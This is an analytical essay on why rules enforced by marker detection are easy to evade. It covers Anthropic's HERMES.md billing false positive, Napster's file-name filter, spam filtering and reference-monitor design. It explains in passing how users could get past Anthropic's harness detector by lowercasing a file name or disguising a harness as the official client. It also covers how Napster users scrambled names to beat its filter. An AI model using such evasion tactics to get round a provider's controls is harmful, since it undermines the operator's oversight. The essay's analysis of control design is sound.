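# Why rules enforced by pattern detection are easily evaded, and what makes a control hold up

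## The HERMES.md case and the terms needed to discuss it

Many rules rely on a sign that usually accompanies the conduct they are meant to stop, because the conduct itself is hard to observe. Antivirus software compares files with fragments of known malicious programs, and a school network blocks web addresses that contain certain words. Such rules are easy to run and often work well at first. They start to fail when people who want to break them learn what the sign is and can change it without effort. From then on, the rules mostly catch people who don't know that the sign matters.

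Claude Code is a programming assistant that the AI company Anthropic includes in its monthly subscriptions. It runs on the user's computer, reads the project there and sends requests to Claude, Anthropic's language model. On April 25, 2026, a user with the handle sasha-id reported that Claude Code had used $200.98 of pay-as-you-go credit while about 86% of the subscription's weekly quota was unused. Most developers record versions of their work with a program called git and attach a short note, called a commit message, to each change. One commit message in sasha-id's project contained the file name "HERMES.md". Hermes is also the name of an automated agent from another company. Anthropic's software treated the file name as a sign of that agent and moved the requests from the flat-rate plan to metered billing.

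### The terms

A *control* is any measure meant to make people or programs follow a rule, by detecting breaches or preventing them. The *target* is the conduct or outcome the rule is meant to address. The target of Anthropic's rule was the use of a flat-rate plan to power another company's harness. A *harness* is the software around an AI model that sends it prompts, runs its commands and feeds back the results. Claude Code is Anthropic's own harness, while Hermes and the more popular OpenClaw are third-party ones.

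A *marker* is the observable sign that a detector looks for in place of the target, in this case a nine-character string. A *detection rule* is a rule enforced by finding a marker and then acting on whoever carries it. Either step can go wrong without the other. If Anthropic's software had simply refused the request when it found the string, sasha-id would have lost an afternoon but kept the $200.98.

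A marker is one kind of *proxy*, a measurable quantity or sign used in place of the target. This case involves two proxies. The volume of computing strained Anthropic's systems, but Anthropic wrote its rule about third-party harnesses, which tend to use a lot of it. Its software then detected those harnesses by searching for a file name that tends to go with one of them. The rule therefore forbids running Hermes for five minutes a week, which doesn't strain the systems, and allows keeping the official client busy all night within the plan's limits, which does.

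*Evasion* means removing or changing the marker while the target conduct continues. A Hermes user who writes "hermes.md" in lowercase in commit messages to stay on the flat rate is evading. *Adversarial adaptation* is the broader term for any change of behaviour intended to defeat a control, including more laborious moves such as writing a program that passes itself off as the official client. A Hermes user whose commit messages never mention the file also escapes the rule, but this is not adaptation unless the user left it out for that purpose.

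A detector can miss a case in which the target conduct is present (a missed breach) or flag one in which it is absent (a *false positive*). The bill in April was a false positive, while evasion produces missed breaches. Neither kind of error proves that the other occurs. An innocent user may carry a marker that a guilty user can't shed, for example. Customers who are wrongly billed are more likely to complain in public than those who evade the detector, so the public record of almost any detection rule will contain more false positives than missed breaches. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases in which the target conduct is present. It doesn't count missed breaches, so a detector can have high precision and still miss most of them.

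A *denylist* forbids the items on it and allows everything else. An *allowlist*, also called default deny, permits the items on it and refuses everything else. The string "HERMES.md" worked like an entry on a denylist, since requests without it went through at the flat rate. Anthropic's written policy was an allowlist, because the plan covered only Anthropic's own applications. Enforcing that policy with a denylist would require adding an entry for every other harness and keeping up with new ones.

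Two more terms describe controls that do not depend on spotting a sign. *Complete mediation* means that every access passes through the check. Anthropic had this, because every request made with a plan login reaches its servers, but it had no reliable fact to check there. A *built-in limit* is a control that works whether or not the subject is honest or willing, because the system gives no other way to act. For example, when a prepaid balance with no automatic top-up reaches zero, requests stop, whatever the project's files are called.

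### Why a flat rate and an automated harness do not mix

A seller who charges a flat monthly price counts on most customers using much less than they could. That assumption is safe for a chatbot, because a person needs time to read the answers and to sleep, but a program can keep sending requests day and night. In an invented example, 100 subscribers each pay $200 a month. Ninety-five of them each use computing that costs the seller $50, while the other five leave agents running and each use $5,000 worth. The seller takes in $20,000 and spends $29,750. Without those five, it would take in $19,000 and spend $4,750.

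The real figures are less certain. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) puts a full day of one autonomous OpenClaw instance at $1,000 to $5,000 at the rates for Anthropic's API, its metered interface for developers. The article gives no source for this range, which seems high. Anthropic charges by the token, a fragment of a word, and at the $3 per million input tokens that the article quotes for one mid-priced model, even $1,000 would buy about 333 million input tokens. List prices also differ from Anthropic's own costs. VentureBeat (2026) is vaguer but easier to believe. It reports that some subscribers on plans of $20 to $200 a month used hundreds or even thousands of dollars of tokens beyond what they paid, which is enough to make the arithmetic above fail.

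Third-party harnesses also cost Anthropic more for the same work. Anthropic builds its own tools so that its servers can reuse text they have already processed, which is called prompt caching. According to VentureBeat, outside tools such as OpenClaw often made poor use of it. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, gave the company's position: "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" (Axios, *The AI agent buffet is closed*, 2026).

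Not everybody accepted that cost was Anthropic's only motive. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and had announced in February that he was joining OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed harness before shutting out open source. Anthropic could have had both motives. The argument here relies only on the cost motive, which was real and gave Anthropic a legitimate distinction to enforce and a reason to enforce it quickly.

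### From the January safeguards to the refund

Anthropic had been tightening its controls for some months. In January 2026 it strengthened its safeguards against programs that imitated the official client to use a plan login. In February a change in its documentation alarmed people who ran their own scripts on a subscription. Thariq, an Anthropic employee, replied that nothing had changed. PiunikaWeb (2026) quotes him as calling the edit "a docs clean up". He said the company wanted to encourage local experiments with the Agent SDK, its kit for building agents, and with `claude -p`, the command that runs Claude Code on a single instruction without a conversation. He added that enforcement was aimed at people who resold tokens.

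Anthropic told subscribers by email that, from April 4, they could no longer use their plan limits for third-party harnesses, "including OpenClaw". The announcement, quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), said these tools put "an outsized strain on our systems". Enforcement started with OpenClaw alone, but the email, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Claude Code Users Will Need to Pay More for OpenClaw*, said the policy "applies to all third-party harnesses" and that more would follow shortly. To keep using such tools, subscribers could pay through an API key or through "extra usage", a pay-as-you-go balance separate from the plan. To soften the change, Anthropic offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription and discounts of up to 30% on prepaid bundles.

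Three weeks later sasha-id filed issue 53262 on GitHub, where Anthropic takes bug reports for Claude Code. The blogger Arthur gives the fullest account in *When Your Coding Agent's String-Matcher Becomes a Billing Decision*. Nothing on the screen had pointed to a file name, so the user copied the project, tested separate branches, and repeatedly halved the set of commit messages until one string remained. This customer wanted the money back, but someone who wanted to cheat could have found the marker in the same way.

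Anthropic's support desk at first acknowledged the fault but declined to pay, saying the company was "unable to issue compensation" for "technical errors that result in incorrect billing routing". The exchange spread, and a discussion on the forum Hacker News drew more than five hundred comments. Thariq then apologised for what he called a "bug with the 3rd party harness detection", which he linked to the way Claude Code adds the project's git status to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. Writing on Hacker News as trq_, he promised everyone affected a full refund and an extra credit equal to a month's subscription, and said that support had no way to pass such bugs to the engineers. He did not say how many people were affected.

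His explanation accounts for much of what happened. Claude Code copies recent commit messages into the system prompt, and the detector evidently read the system prompt. Presumably it was meant to find "HERMES.md" in text added by the Hermes harness, but it found the string in text a customer had written. Anthropic has not explained why it checked the prompt at all, but the way Hermes works suggests a reason. *Claude Code*, a documentation page from Hermes's maker, Nous Research, describes two ways for the agent to run Anthropic's tool and recommends `claude -p` for most tasks. Requests sent that way come from the genuine official client, through a command whose use Anthropic had encouraged in February. They would pass a check on the client's identity, leaving little except their content to distinguish Hermes from a person typing.

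### What the table of triggers establishes

The test that sasha-id published takes a few seconds to run. It creates a new project, adds one file, test.txt, commits it with the message "add HERMES.md", and asks Claude Code through `claude -p` to say hello. The request failed with an error that the account was out of extra usage, although the plan still had quota left. The other lines vary the name and where it appears.

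| Commit message | File in the project | Billing |
|---|---|---|
| "add HERMES.md" | test.txt | extra usage |
| "add hermes.md" | test.txt | plan quota |
| "add HERMES.txt" | test.txt | plan quota |
| "add AGENTS.md" | test.txt | plan quota |
| no mention of the name | HERMES.md | plan quota |

The first line is a false positive by construction, because no Hermes agent was running. The project had no file called HERMES.md, and the name appeared only in a note.

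The second line puts the name in lowercase, and billing returns to normal. The detector was therefore matching exact characters, regardless of what the name referred to. The third line keeps the capitals but changes the ending to ".txt", which also restores normal billing, so the word "HERMES" alone was not the trigger. AGENTS.md, in the fourth line, is a common name for a file of instructions to coding agents of any make. It did not trigger the detector, which rules out the idea that Anthropic's software was reacting to signs of agent use in general.

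The last line is the oddest because the project did contain a file called HERMES.md, which one would expect a search for Hermes users to catch. The request still went through at the flat rate because the commit message didn't mention HERMES.md. This fits Thariq's account, since the system prompt sent to Anthropic included the commit message but not the name of the file on disk.

The harm is well documented. Anthropic charged a customer who was not running the forbidden software as if they were, then acknowledged a bug and refunded the money. The claim that the rule was easy to evade has a different basis. Its best-known statement is in Pico's *Your Git History Is Now a Billing Signal* (2026), which points out that a developer with a real harness could rename HERMES.md to AGENT_CONFIG.md and keep using it. "Governance that's bypassable by renaming a file isn't governance," Pico wrote. He has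 a commercial interest in the remedy he recommends, which is declared identity. His post ends with an advertisement for AgentLair, which issues signed tokens that state an agent's identity.

He also gets some of the mechanism wrong. He says the string could be anywhere in a project's history, so a file committed two years ago might raise today's bill. The table and Thariq's explanation point to recent commit messages only, so an old message could raise the bill mainly in a project that nobody has committed to since.

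The table does support his claim about renaming, though, and shows that evasion is even easier than he supposed. A developer can leave the file's name unchanged and just type it in lower case in the commit message. It remains unproven that this would have kept Anthropic from detecting an actual Hermes user. Every test in the table concerns what a customer writes in a project, and none covers a session in which Hermes itself was running and may have left other traces. It is reasonable to infer that renaming defeats this particular marker, but nobody has produced a count of people who evaded the rule, so the claim that many did it this way is a guess.

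Some reports suggest that Anthropic was looking for more than one string. On April 30 Theo Browne, a developer with a large following, reported similar trouble with the word "OpenClaw". Arthur collected the replies. One person wrote a fragment of OpenClaw's data format into a commit message and saw the session disconnect and the usage meter jump to 100%. Another paid $0.20 in extra usage for the prompt "hi". Several others tried and saw nothing unusual. These mixed results could mean that Anthropic had switched on a rule for only some accounts, or that a few of the reports were mistaken, so they are much weaker evidence than the April case that Anthropic confirmed.

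Commenters on Hacker News argued more about what followed a match than about the search itself. One said Anthropic should have blocked unapproved clients with an ordinary error instead of silently changing how they were billed. Another wondered whether the silence was deliberate, since people could have learned from a warning which marker to avoid. If so, Anthropic was protecting the marker in a way that hurt the people it wrongly flagged. The second commenter preferred a signature that only the official client could produce, but acknowledged that a determined customer might extract the key, since the client runs on the customer's machine.

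### The policy since May 2026

On May 13 Anthropic announced that each subscriber would have two separate budgets from June 15, according to The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use*. Chat and interactive Claude Code would draw on the plan as before. The Agent SDK, `claude -p` and third-party applications built on the SDK would draw on a monthly credit of $20 to $200, charged at full API prices. The new rule separated interactive from programmatic use. A person who typed `claude -p` and a Hermes agent that issued the same command would draw on the same credit, so nobody would need a file name to tell them apart. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) described the change as both the return of outside tools and a new limit on paying customers, who reacted badly. Browne estimated that people who worked through such tools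 would see their usage cut by a factor of 25.

The new arrangement never took effect because Anthropic paused it on June 15. In a notice on its help page, *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, the company stated that the SDK, `claude -p` and "third-party app usage" all still drew on subscription limits. This probably did not end the April restriction, though the evidence is thin, a single personal blog post. The July 6 post, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), reproduces a warning that a third-party harness called Pi displayed to anyone who signed in with a Claude plan, stating that such use counted as extra usage and was billed per token. The two statements are consistent if the pause concerned applications built on Anthropic's SDK, which the May plan covered, and left other harnesses under the April restriction.

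Since October 7, Max and Team subscribers have also been able to claim monthly credits for metered API use. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists $100 or $200 on the two Max plans, and $20 or $100 a seat on Team plans, pooled up to $500. Pro, the cheapest paid plan, gets none. To use the credits, a subscriber links the plan to an account on Anthropic's developer platform and works with an API key from that account. When the credits run out, requests stop unless the account holds purchased credits or has automatic top-up, and they never draw on plan limits. Nothing changed for anyone who signs in with the plan itself, and their use of the SDK and `claude -p` still draws on plan limits.

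Under the current rule, in Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* as of late October, plan logins are for "ordinary use of Claude Code and other native Anthropic applications". Developers who build products on Claude should use API keys. They may not offer a Claude login inside their own applications or route requests through a customer's plan on the customer's behalf. An end user may sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code even if another company hosts it.

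Anthropic then wrote part of this into its general conditions. The Russian technology site iXBT reported the change on November 4 in *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* ("Anthropic has banned reselling and proxying access to Claude", 2026), and said it would take effect on November 12. The clause in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to sell or pass on access to Claude in ways that Anthropic hasn't approved. It covers services that send other people's requests through a consumer plan, and services that give a false account of which product or client is in use. Disguising a harness as Claude Code now breaks a written rule, however much computing the service uses.

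The rules remain unclear about individuals who connect a third-party harness to their own plan and resell nothing. The October rules mainly cover developers who act for their users, and the November clause covers people who provide access to others. The April email did cover these individuals, whose usage went to a separate bill. Anthropic commits to very little on enforcement. It reserves the right to act "without prior notice" and does not disclose which signs it now looks for.

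## The view that detection works if it is kept up to date

One answer to the HERMES.md case is that Anthropic ran a bad filter and a good one would have worked. People who hold this view claim that a filter can make breaking the rule more trouble than it is worth for most people, not that it can catch everyone. Someone who would run a forbidden program if it took one click may give up if it takes an evening of reading forums. Those who persist may be few enough to tolerate or to pursue one by one. When a trick spreads to casual users, the operator adds it to the filter and the evaders have to find a new one.

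The argument holds only if evasion takes some effort, or at least time, and the operator revises the filter before the newest trick becomes common knowledge. Antivirus companies and email providers rely on this approach, and researchers have measured how often attackers evade antivirus software. The filter that the music service Napster ran from March to July 2001 is the hardest test of the view, because millions of people wanted to defeat it and a federal judge was watching the results.

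### How Napster compared names

Napster let people copy music from each other's computers without the songs passing through its servers. Each user's program sent Napster the names of the files it was offering, and Napster added them to an index that other users could search. The major record companies sued in December 1999. In February 2001 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, held that Napster had to police its index, but that the record companies first had to tell it which works and files to look for.

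The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, turned this into an order on March 5. The version for two of the lawsuits, *Metallica v. Napster, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2001), required the plaintiffs to supply the title and artist of each work, the name of at least one Napster file containing it, and a certificate that they owned the rights. Napster then had three business days to block the work. Both sides had to take "reasonable measures" to find variant spellings. Patel wrote in a note that, because users named their own files, relief that relied on the plaintiffs to identify each infringing file "would be illusory". She therefore required Napster to search for the listed works as well as the listed file names.

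Napster had switched on its filter the evening before. In its first report to the court, dated March 12, Napster (2001) explained how the filter worked. When a user logged in, the server checked every file name in two stages before adding it to the index. The first stage split the name into lower-case words and looked for any artist on the list, then for any title. It blocked the file if the name contained both an artist and one of that artist's titles. It needed both because many songs share a title. One online database listed 222 writers, composers and arrangers for "Ave Maria".

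The second stage removed the folder, file extension, punctuation and spaces, then compared what remained with a list of known infringing names. For example, "Metallica - Enter Sandman.mp3" became "metallicaentersandman". Unlike Anthropic's HERMES.md detector, Napster's filter could not be evaded by typing a name in lower case.

The first stage was strict about word order, however, and allowed nothing between the words of a title. Napster gave the court these results for one song:

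| File name offered | First result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Metallica - Enter Sandman | blocked | artist and title found |
| Metallica - Enter Sandman Live | blocked | artist and title found |
| Metallica - Enter the Sandman | allowed | extra word in the title |
| Metallica - Sandman Enter | allowed | title words out of order |
| Metallica - Sandman | allowed | title word missing |
| Enter Sandman | allowed | no artist named |

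By the time of the report, Napster had put the names that got through on a list of variants. The second line is a false positive, because Metallica had asked Napster to block its studio recordings but not its live ones.

### What users did to the names

IT World Canada searched for three of the blocked songs on the filter's first full day and found two. On a single server, more than 100 users were offering "Enter Sandman" under names such as "Inner Sandman" and "Sandman". Billy Joel's "Piano Man" got through because the files gave the singer as "Joel, Billy". Many of these names were probably older than the filter, since people mishear titles and put surnames first without meaning to evade anything.

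Users soon began deliberately disguising the names of artists and songs. The record companies collected examples such as "John Llennon", "Hey 2 Jude" and "Eight (piss-off RIAA) Days a Week", the last aimed at their trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, other users spelled names backwards, and the filter caught only some of the misspellings.

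These names were useful because Napster's search engine accepted looser matches than its filter did. Napster had built the search engine for people who half remembered a title, and relied on them to pick the right song from the results. Nobody checked the filter's decisions, so it required a closer match. A user could misspell a name badly enough to pass the filter and still have it turn up in a search. The record companies wanted the filter to match names as loosely as the search engine did. Napster replied that this would block much lawful music, noting that the plaintiffs' own search for "Abracadabra" had returned songs by at least six different artists.

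There is also a good argument from Napster that filters can win. A disguised name has to remain recognisable, or nobody will find the file. Each extra change means fewer people will find it, until the disguise defeats its purpose. A programmer who types "hermes.md" in lower case faces no such limit, since no stranger has to find the note.

Software then removed most of that effort. A rival service, Aimster, offered a "Pig Encoder" that moved the first letter of each file name to the end. Aimster withdrew the program at Napster's request, but Pinsent Masons reported that a Canadian company was still running a similar one and that a third, Catnap, went further. Catnap sat between the user and Napster's server and scrambled every file name into nonsense, while other Catnap users could search and download as before. A casual user now only had to download a free program, instead of thinking up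 misspellings or guessing other people's.

Napster kept revising its filter. In its third report, of April 3, Napster (2001) described a filter that treated digits stuck to a word as separate words, so that "All2 Along2 the2 Watchtower2" no longer got through. It had begun to block searches for listed songs as well as the files. It was also choosing keywords by hand, so that "Jimi" and "Purple" together were enough to block a file. Napster threatened to expel users who disguised names, and deleted bulletin board messages that explained how. It had hired 15 more people, put about 30% of its workforce on the task, and paid a company called Gracenote $750,000 for six months' use of a database of misspellings.

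All this effort still left Napster slower than its users, who could rename a file in seconds. In March it could load new entries only once every 24 hours, and each time it had to restart its servers and disconnect millions of people.

The division of labour made matters worse, because Patel had asked two opponents in a lawsuit to maintain a list together, and each could gain by showing that the other had failed. The record companies said they had to give Napster only lists of works, not file names. Napster complained that more than half of the 660,000 pairs of artists and titles it had received came without a file name, and that the companies had supplied no variant spellings of artists or titles. It estimated that about 10% of the roughly eight million file names they did send were attached to the wrong song. For example, one notice identified a file as the Beach Boys' "Fun, Fun, Fun" when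 it was a Vengaboys track in a folder called "fun stuff".

### What the numbers measured

The figures usually quoted about the filter are counts of different things. Pinsent Masons' figure of around 135,000 titles is an early total of the record companies' submissions. By March 27 the companies claimed to have supplied more than 675,000 works and at least eight million file names, as the Los Angeles Times' *Napster Compliance Under Fire* reported. Napster's own list of cleaned-up file names grew from about 115,000 on March 12 to 1,301,104 in Napster's *Media Q&A for Compliance Report* of March 20, and to 1,717,602 on April 3.

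The claim that Napster had blocked 1.7 million files comes from that last number, which is a count of names on a list. One name might cover copies on thousands of computers or on none that were online that day, so the total shows how hard Napster was working but is weak evidence of how well the filter worked.

The reported 60% fall in traffic has a similar problem. Pinsent Masons attributed the figure to Napster, but it probably describes the number of songs on offer. The research firm Webnoize found that the average user was sharing 71 songs, down 59% from 172, according to The Irish Times' *Napster trading drops as filter kicks in*. Napster's chief executive, Barry (2001), said in *Statement of Hank Barry In Response to RIAA's March 27 Filing* that the whole index had fallen 57%, from 370 million files to 160 million. Spot checks by the Pew Research Center, which had no stake in the case,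 found that files per user had dropped from 180–200 to 70–80. The decline in songs on offer is therefore well supported, though it includes lawful recordings that Napster blocked by mistake.

Downloads held up better at first. Webnoize estimated 2.79 billion for February and 2.49 billion for March, according to The Register's *Napster downloads rocket* (2001). Downloads in the last week of March were 25% higher than in the week before, as one would expect if users were learning to rename files. Napster's late-March revisions then seem to have taken effect. CBS News' *Webnoize Says Napster Use Drops* gives 1.59 billion downloads for April, and the E-Commerce Times' *Napster Downloads Fall 87 Percent Since February* puts May at about an eighth of the February level. Most major-label songs were hard to find by the end of April, according to Streaming Media's *Napster Users Flock to Gnutella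 Network*.

February may have been a misleading starting point for measuring the fall in downloads, because users who expected a shutdown rushed to download songs. They downloaded 250 million on the weekend before the Ninth Circuit ruled, compared with 168 million on the last weekend of January, according to Digital Journal's *91 Million Songs Downloaded Using Napster*. But Webnoize had also estimated nearly three billion downloads for January, so the rush can't explain much of the later fall.

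The average number of people using Napster at once also fell, by 46% between February and May. This explains only part of the 87% fall in downloads, because those who remained were each downloading about three-quarters less. The filter is the most likely reason, and it probably drove away many of those who left.

People who left Napster did not necessarily stop copying music. Pinsent Masons cites a Webnoize estimate that daily users of Gnutella, a file-sharing network with no central index to filter, had risen from between 10,000 and 20,000 to 250,000. Streaming Media gives much lower figures from another tracker, an increase from 24,000 to 37,500 between April 2 and May 14. The size of the movement is therefore uncertain, but both estimates show Gnutella growing. The rule was meant to stop unlicensed copying, and the download figures cover only the copying done on Napster.

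The record companies had little patience with gradual improvement, and told the court in March that nearly all the music Napster claimed to have filtered was still available on the service. The RIAA's *New Filing Details Napster Failure to Comply with Court Order* (2001) asked for either better technology or a "filter-in" system that would list only authorised songs, a form of default deny. Out-Law reported that at a hearing in April Patel called Napster's efforts "disgraceful" and said that "maybe the system needs to be closed down". She appointed an independent expert, A. J. Nichols, to advise her on what was technically possible.

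### From names to sounds

The record companies first suggested that Napster recognise files by their MD5 checksums. A checksum is a short code computed from all the data in a file. MD5 ignores the file's name, so renaming a file would not have evaded the check. But the code changes completely if even one bit of the file changes, so anyone could give a song a new checksum by trimming a fraction of a second of silence. Two people who copy the same song from a CD also often produce slightly different files. Metallica had sent Napster 470,846 checksums for about 96 works, or nearly 5,000 for each.

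An audio fingerprint is also a short code, but the program computes it from features of the sound, then looks for a close match in a database of known recordings. Two copies with different names and checksums have nearly the same fingerprint because they sound the same. A user can evade a name filter by renaming the file, but has to alter the recording itself to evade a good fingerprint filter. An alteration large enough to prevent a match is likely to spoil the song for the person who wants it.

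Executives at two companies that sold fingerprinting technology told eWeek that nobody could alter a fingerprint without significantly changing the sound. They had a product to promote, and eWeek's *Napsters Nine Lives* also quotes David Wagner, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who expected songs to slip through. In principle, a program like Catnap could have evaded fingerprinting by scrambling the recording as well as its name and restoring both after the download.

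In April Napster argued that fingerprinting wasn't ready because the vendors' databases covered only a small fraction of commonly played songs and identification was too slow. Napster said it needed to check at least 100,000 files per second. One vendor claimed that an identification took a little under half a second, so Napster would have had to run tens of thousands at once. Napster also objected on legal grounds that the Ninth Circuit had limited the company's duties to what its existing system could do, and that system did not read the contents of users' files.

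By the summer Napster had installed a fingerprint filter anyway. On July 1 it suspended all downloads after finding a problem with the new software, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Napster Acts to Relaunch Song Service* (2001). At a closed hearing on July 11, Napster told Patel that the filter was 99.4% effective, according to an internal memo by Barry that Hits Daily Double obtained (*Napster Gets Some "Very Bad News"*). Patel replied that she expected the company "to get down to zero, as close thereto as … humanly possible", and ordered it to keep downloads switched off until she was satisfied. Napster's lawyer, Steven Cohen, said its engineers did not think zero was achievable, according to Stereophile's *Last Gasp for Napster?*.

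Both of them had a point. The labels and publishers had listed 950,000 songs by then. If the error rate applied to songs, a filter that missed 0.6% would have left about 5,700 available. Every person who downloaded one could offer it to others, so a single missed copy might supply everyone who wanted it. But a filter that has to recognise millions of files made by strangers is unlikely to reach an error rate of zero, and a court that requires one has in effect ordered the service to close.

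The Ninth Circuit suspended the shutdown order while it considered Napster's appeal, but on March 25, 2002 it upheld Patel on every point, and the free service never reopened. In the opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.*, the judges found that the original filter had "proved to be vulnerable to user-defined variations in file names" and that the new one did not share this weakness, so Patel could require Napster to use it. The judges also read her demand for zero more narrowly than Napster had. It covered only works that the record companies had properly notified Napster about, and for those Napster had to do everything feasible.

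By May, Napster's name filter had deterred most casual copying on the service. Napster is often remembered as proof that filters don't work, but defenders of filtering never claimed to meet the standard it failed. The case still counts against them, because some users were getting past the filter even after Napster had added well over a million names in a month, and its largest technical advance was to examine the music instead of the names.

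### Why spam filters have lasted

Email providers have kept a filter useful for more than twenty years against people who make money by defeating it. Early spam filters resembled Napster's, with lists of forbidden words and senders that somebody had to maintain. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham proposed that the filter learn the signs itself. He gave it about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and it counted how often each word appeared in either pile. From those counts it estimated, for each word, the probability that a message containing it was spam. For a new message it took the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from an even 0.5 and combined them. With two words of probability a and b, the formula is:

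P = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If both words have a probability of 0.95, P is about 0.997. Graham's filter treated anything above 0.9 as spam. He counted each appearance of a word in the good pile twice to protect legitimate mail. He reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate mail, though he had tested it only on his own mail.

Misspelling works badly against a filter of this kind. When a Napster user wrote "Llennon", an employee had to notice the new spelling and add it to a list. When a spammer replaces the "o" in a suspicious word with a zero, the filter has no data on the new spelling at first. But after the recipient has marked a few such messages as spam, the misspelling becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling, because hardly anyone else uses it.

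Graham believed that spammers could get round any other obstacle but would always have to deliver their sales pitch. "The Achilles heel of the spammers is their message," he wrote. Audio fingerprints were hard to evade for the same reason. In both cases the filter examines the part that the evader can't change much without defeating the purpose of the evasion.

Spammers can still add words to a message. If the message in the example also contained two innocent words with a probability of 0.05 each, P would fall from 0.997 to exactly 0.5 and the message would get through. *Adversarial Classification* (2004), by Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues, analyses such moves by treating spam filtering as a game. The spammer gains something when a message arrives and loses something with each change to it, perhaps because the advertisement becomes less persuasive. A rational spammer looks for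 the set of changes that gets the message past the filter with the smallest loss, and gives up if even that loss is greater than the gain from delivery.

The filter's designer can make the same calculation. For each message that looks innocent, the improved filter estimates which spam messages a spammer might have turned into it, and how likely those originals were. A message that the old filter would have narrowly passed becomes suspicious if it looks the way a disguised advertisement would. In experiments on email, Dalvi and colleagues found that this filter did much better against an adapting spammer than an ordinarily trained one. They had to assume that each side knew a good deal about the other's methods and costs, which real opponents have to guess. Even so, their model makes the case for updated detection more exact. The filter succeeds when evading it costs the spammer more than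 it earns, even if evasion remains possible.

Google claimed in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (2023) that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. Outsiders can't check the percentage, and Google can count only the misses that it or its users recognise. Gmail also relies on more than the wording of messages. In the same announcement, Google required bulk senders to authenticate their mail so that Gmail could tell who was really sending it.

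If Gmail's figures are accurate, up to about 15 million unwanted messages still get through each day. Nobody proposes to close Gmail over them, because a recipient can delete a stray advertisement in a second and suffers no further harm. Patel closed Napster when its filtering was at 99.4%. The two percentages measure different things, but they are much closer together than the failure rates each operator's critics would tolerate.

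Gmail's users also help it catch spam, because they don't want it and they show Google what its filter missed each time they mark a message. On Napster, the recipient wanted the song as much as the sender wanted to share it. Neither had any reason to report a disguised file, and both were willing to install the same program to hide it. Spammers can't disguise messages in this way because they can't rely on recipients to install a decoder to read an advertisement.

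Anthropic's position with HERMES.md was closer to Napster's in most of these respects. A Hermes user could leave the file name out of a commit message without making the agent any less useful, and had no reason to tell Anthropic what its detector had missed. But Anthropic could let some offenders go undetected, which Patel did not allow Napster to do. A few undetected Hermes users would have used some of its computing time, and it could have waited for a better sign before charging anyone.

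## The view that limits should be built into the system

Gmail can let some spam through because a stray advertisement does little harm. Security engineers often work on systems where a single miss is a disaster, such as a computer that holds military secrets. The operator of such a system can't wait for a trick to become common before adding it to a filter, because the first person to use the trick may copy everything.

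Many of these engineers therefore object to the filter itself, however well its operator maintains it. A list of bad things includes only what somebody has already noticed, and an attacker needs just one thing that isn't on it. These engineers would rather list what is allowed and build the system so that it can't do anything else. The operator then has to know what legitimate users need, which is often easier to find out than what an attacker will think of next.

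### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, and some with none, to share the same computers. Until then it had mostly cleared every user for the most secret file on the machine and kept everyone else out. Sharing created a new danger. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) called it the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to get at other people's data or take over the machine.

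The study's panel of specialists doubted that anyone could make a computer safe by finding and fixing its flaws. Testers called tiger teams had tried to break into existing systems, and every team the panel knew of had succeeded. Fixing the flaws a team found did not guarantee that no others remained. Even a failed attempt would prove little, because the result depended on the testers' skill.

The panel proposed sending every request through a single checkpoint, the *reference monitor*. The monitor uses a table in which each row is a user or program, each column is something it might act on, such as a file or a printer, and each cell lists the permitted actions. When a program tries to write to a file, the monitor looks up the cell and blocks the attempt unless "write" is listed. An empty cell means no access, so the table is an allowlist.

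Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- **It must always be invoked.** If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standards.
- **Nobody must be able to tamper with it.** A user who can rewrite the table can grant himself anything.
- **It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.** Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

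The study applied these requirements to a commercial computer of the time, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But a program that needed to read or write data elsewhere had to go through the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either. It had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify, and testers had broken into it several times, so it could not protect itself from tampering.

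The reference monitor also relies on things outside it. Somebody has to identify each user correctly and protect the hardware and the communication lines. A thief who logs in with a colleague's password gets all of that colleague's permissions, even though the monitor is working correctly. The programmers who build the monitor could leave a hidden way in, so Anderson wanted people with security clearances to write that part of the system.

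### Principles for designing a control

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight principles for designing secure systems. Four of them help explain why some rules are harder to evade than others: fail-safe defaults, complete mediation, least privilege and open design.

A system with *fail-safe defaults* refuses access unless it has a reason to grant it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to enter. The main argument for this principle is that it makes mistakes more likely to be noticed. If the operator of an allowlist forgets an item, somebody who needs it will soon complain. If the operator of a denylist forgets one, somebody gets in and has no reason to report it, so the mistake can go unnoticed for years.

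Complete mediation requires a check on every request, including those made during start-up, shutdown and maintenance. Reusing an earlier result saves time but is risky. Suppose a server checks an employee's permission at nine o'clock and relies on the result all day. If the company dismisses the employee at noon, he can still read its files in the afternoon. The check also needs a reliable way to identify who is making each request, which Anthropic lacked in the HERMES.md case.

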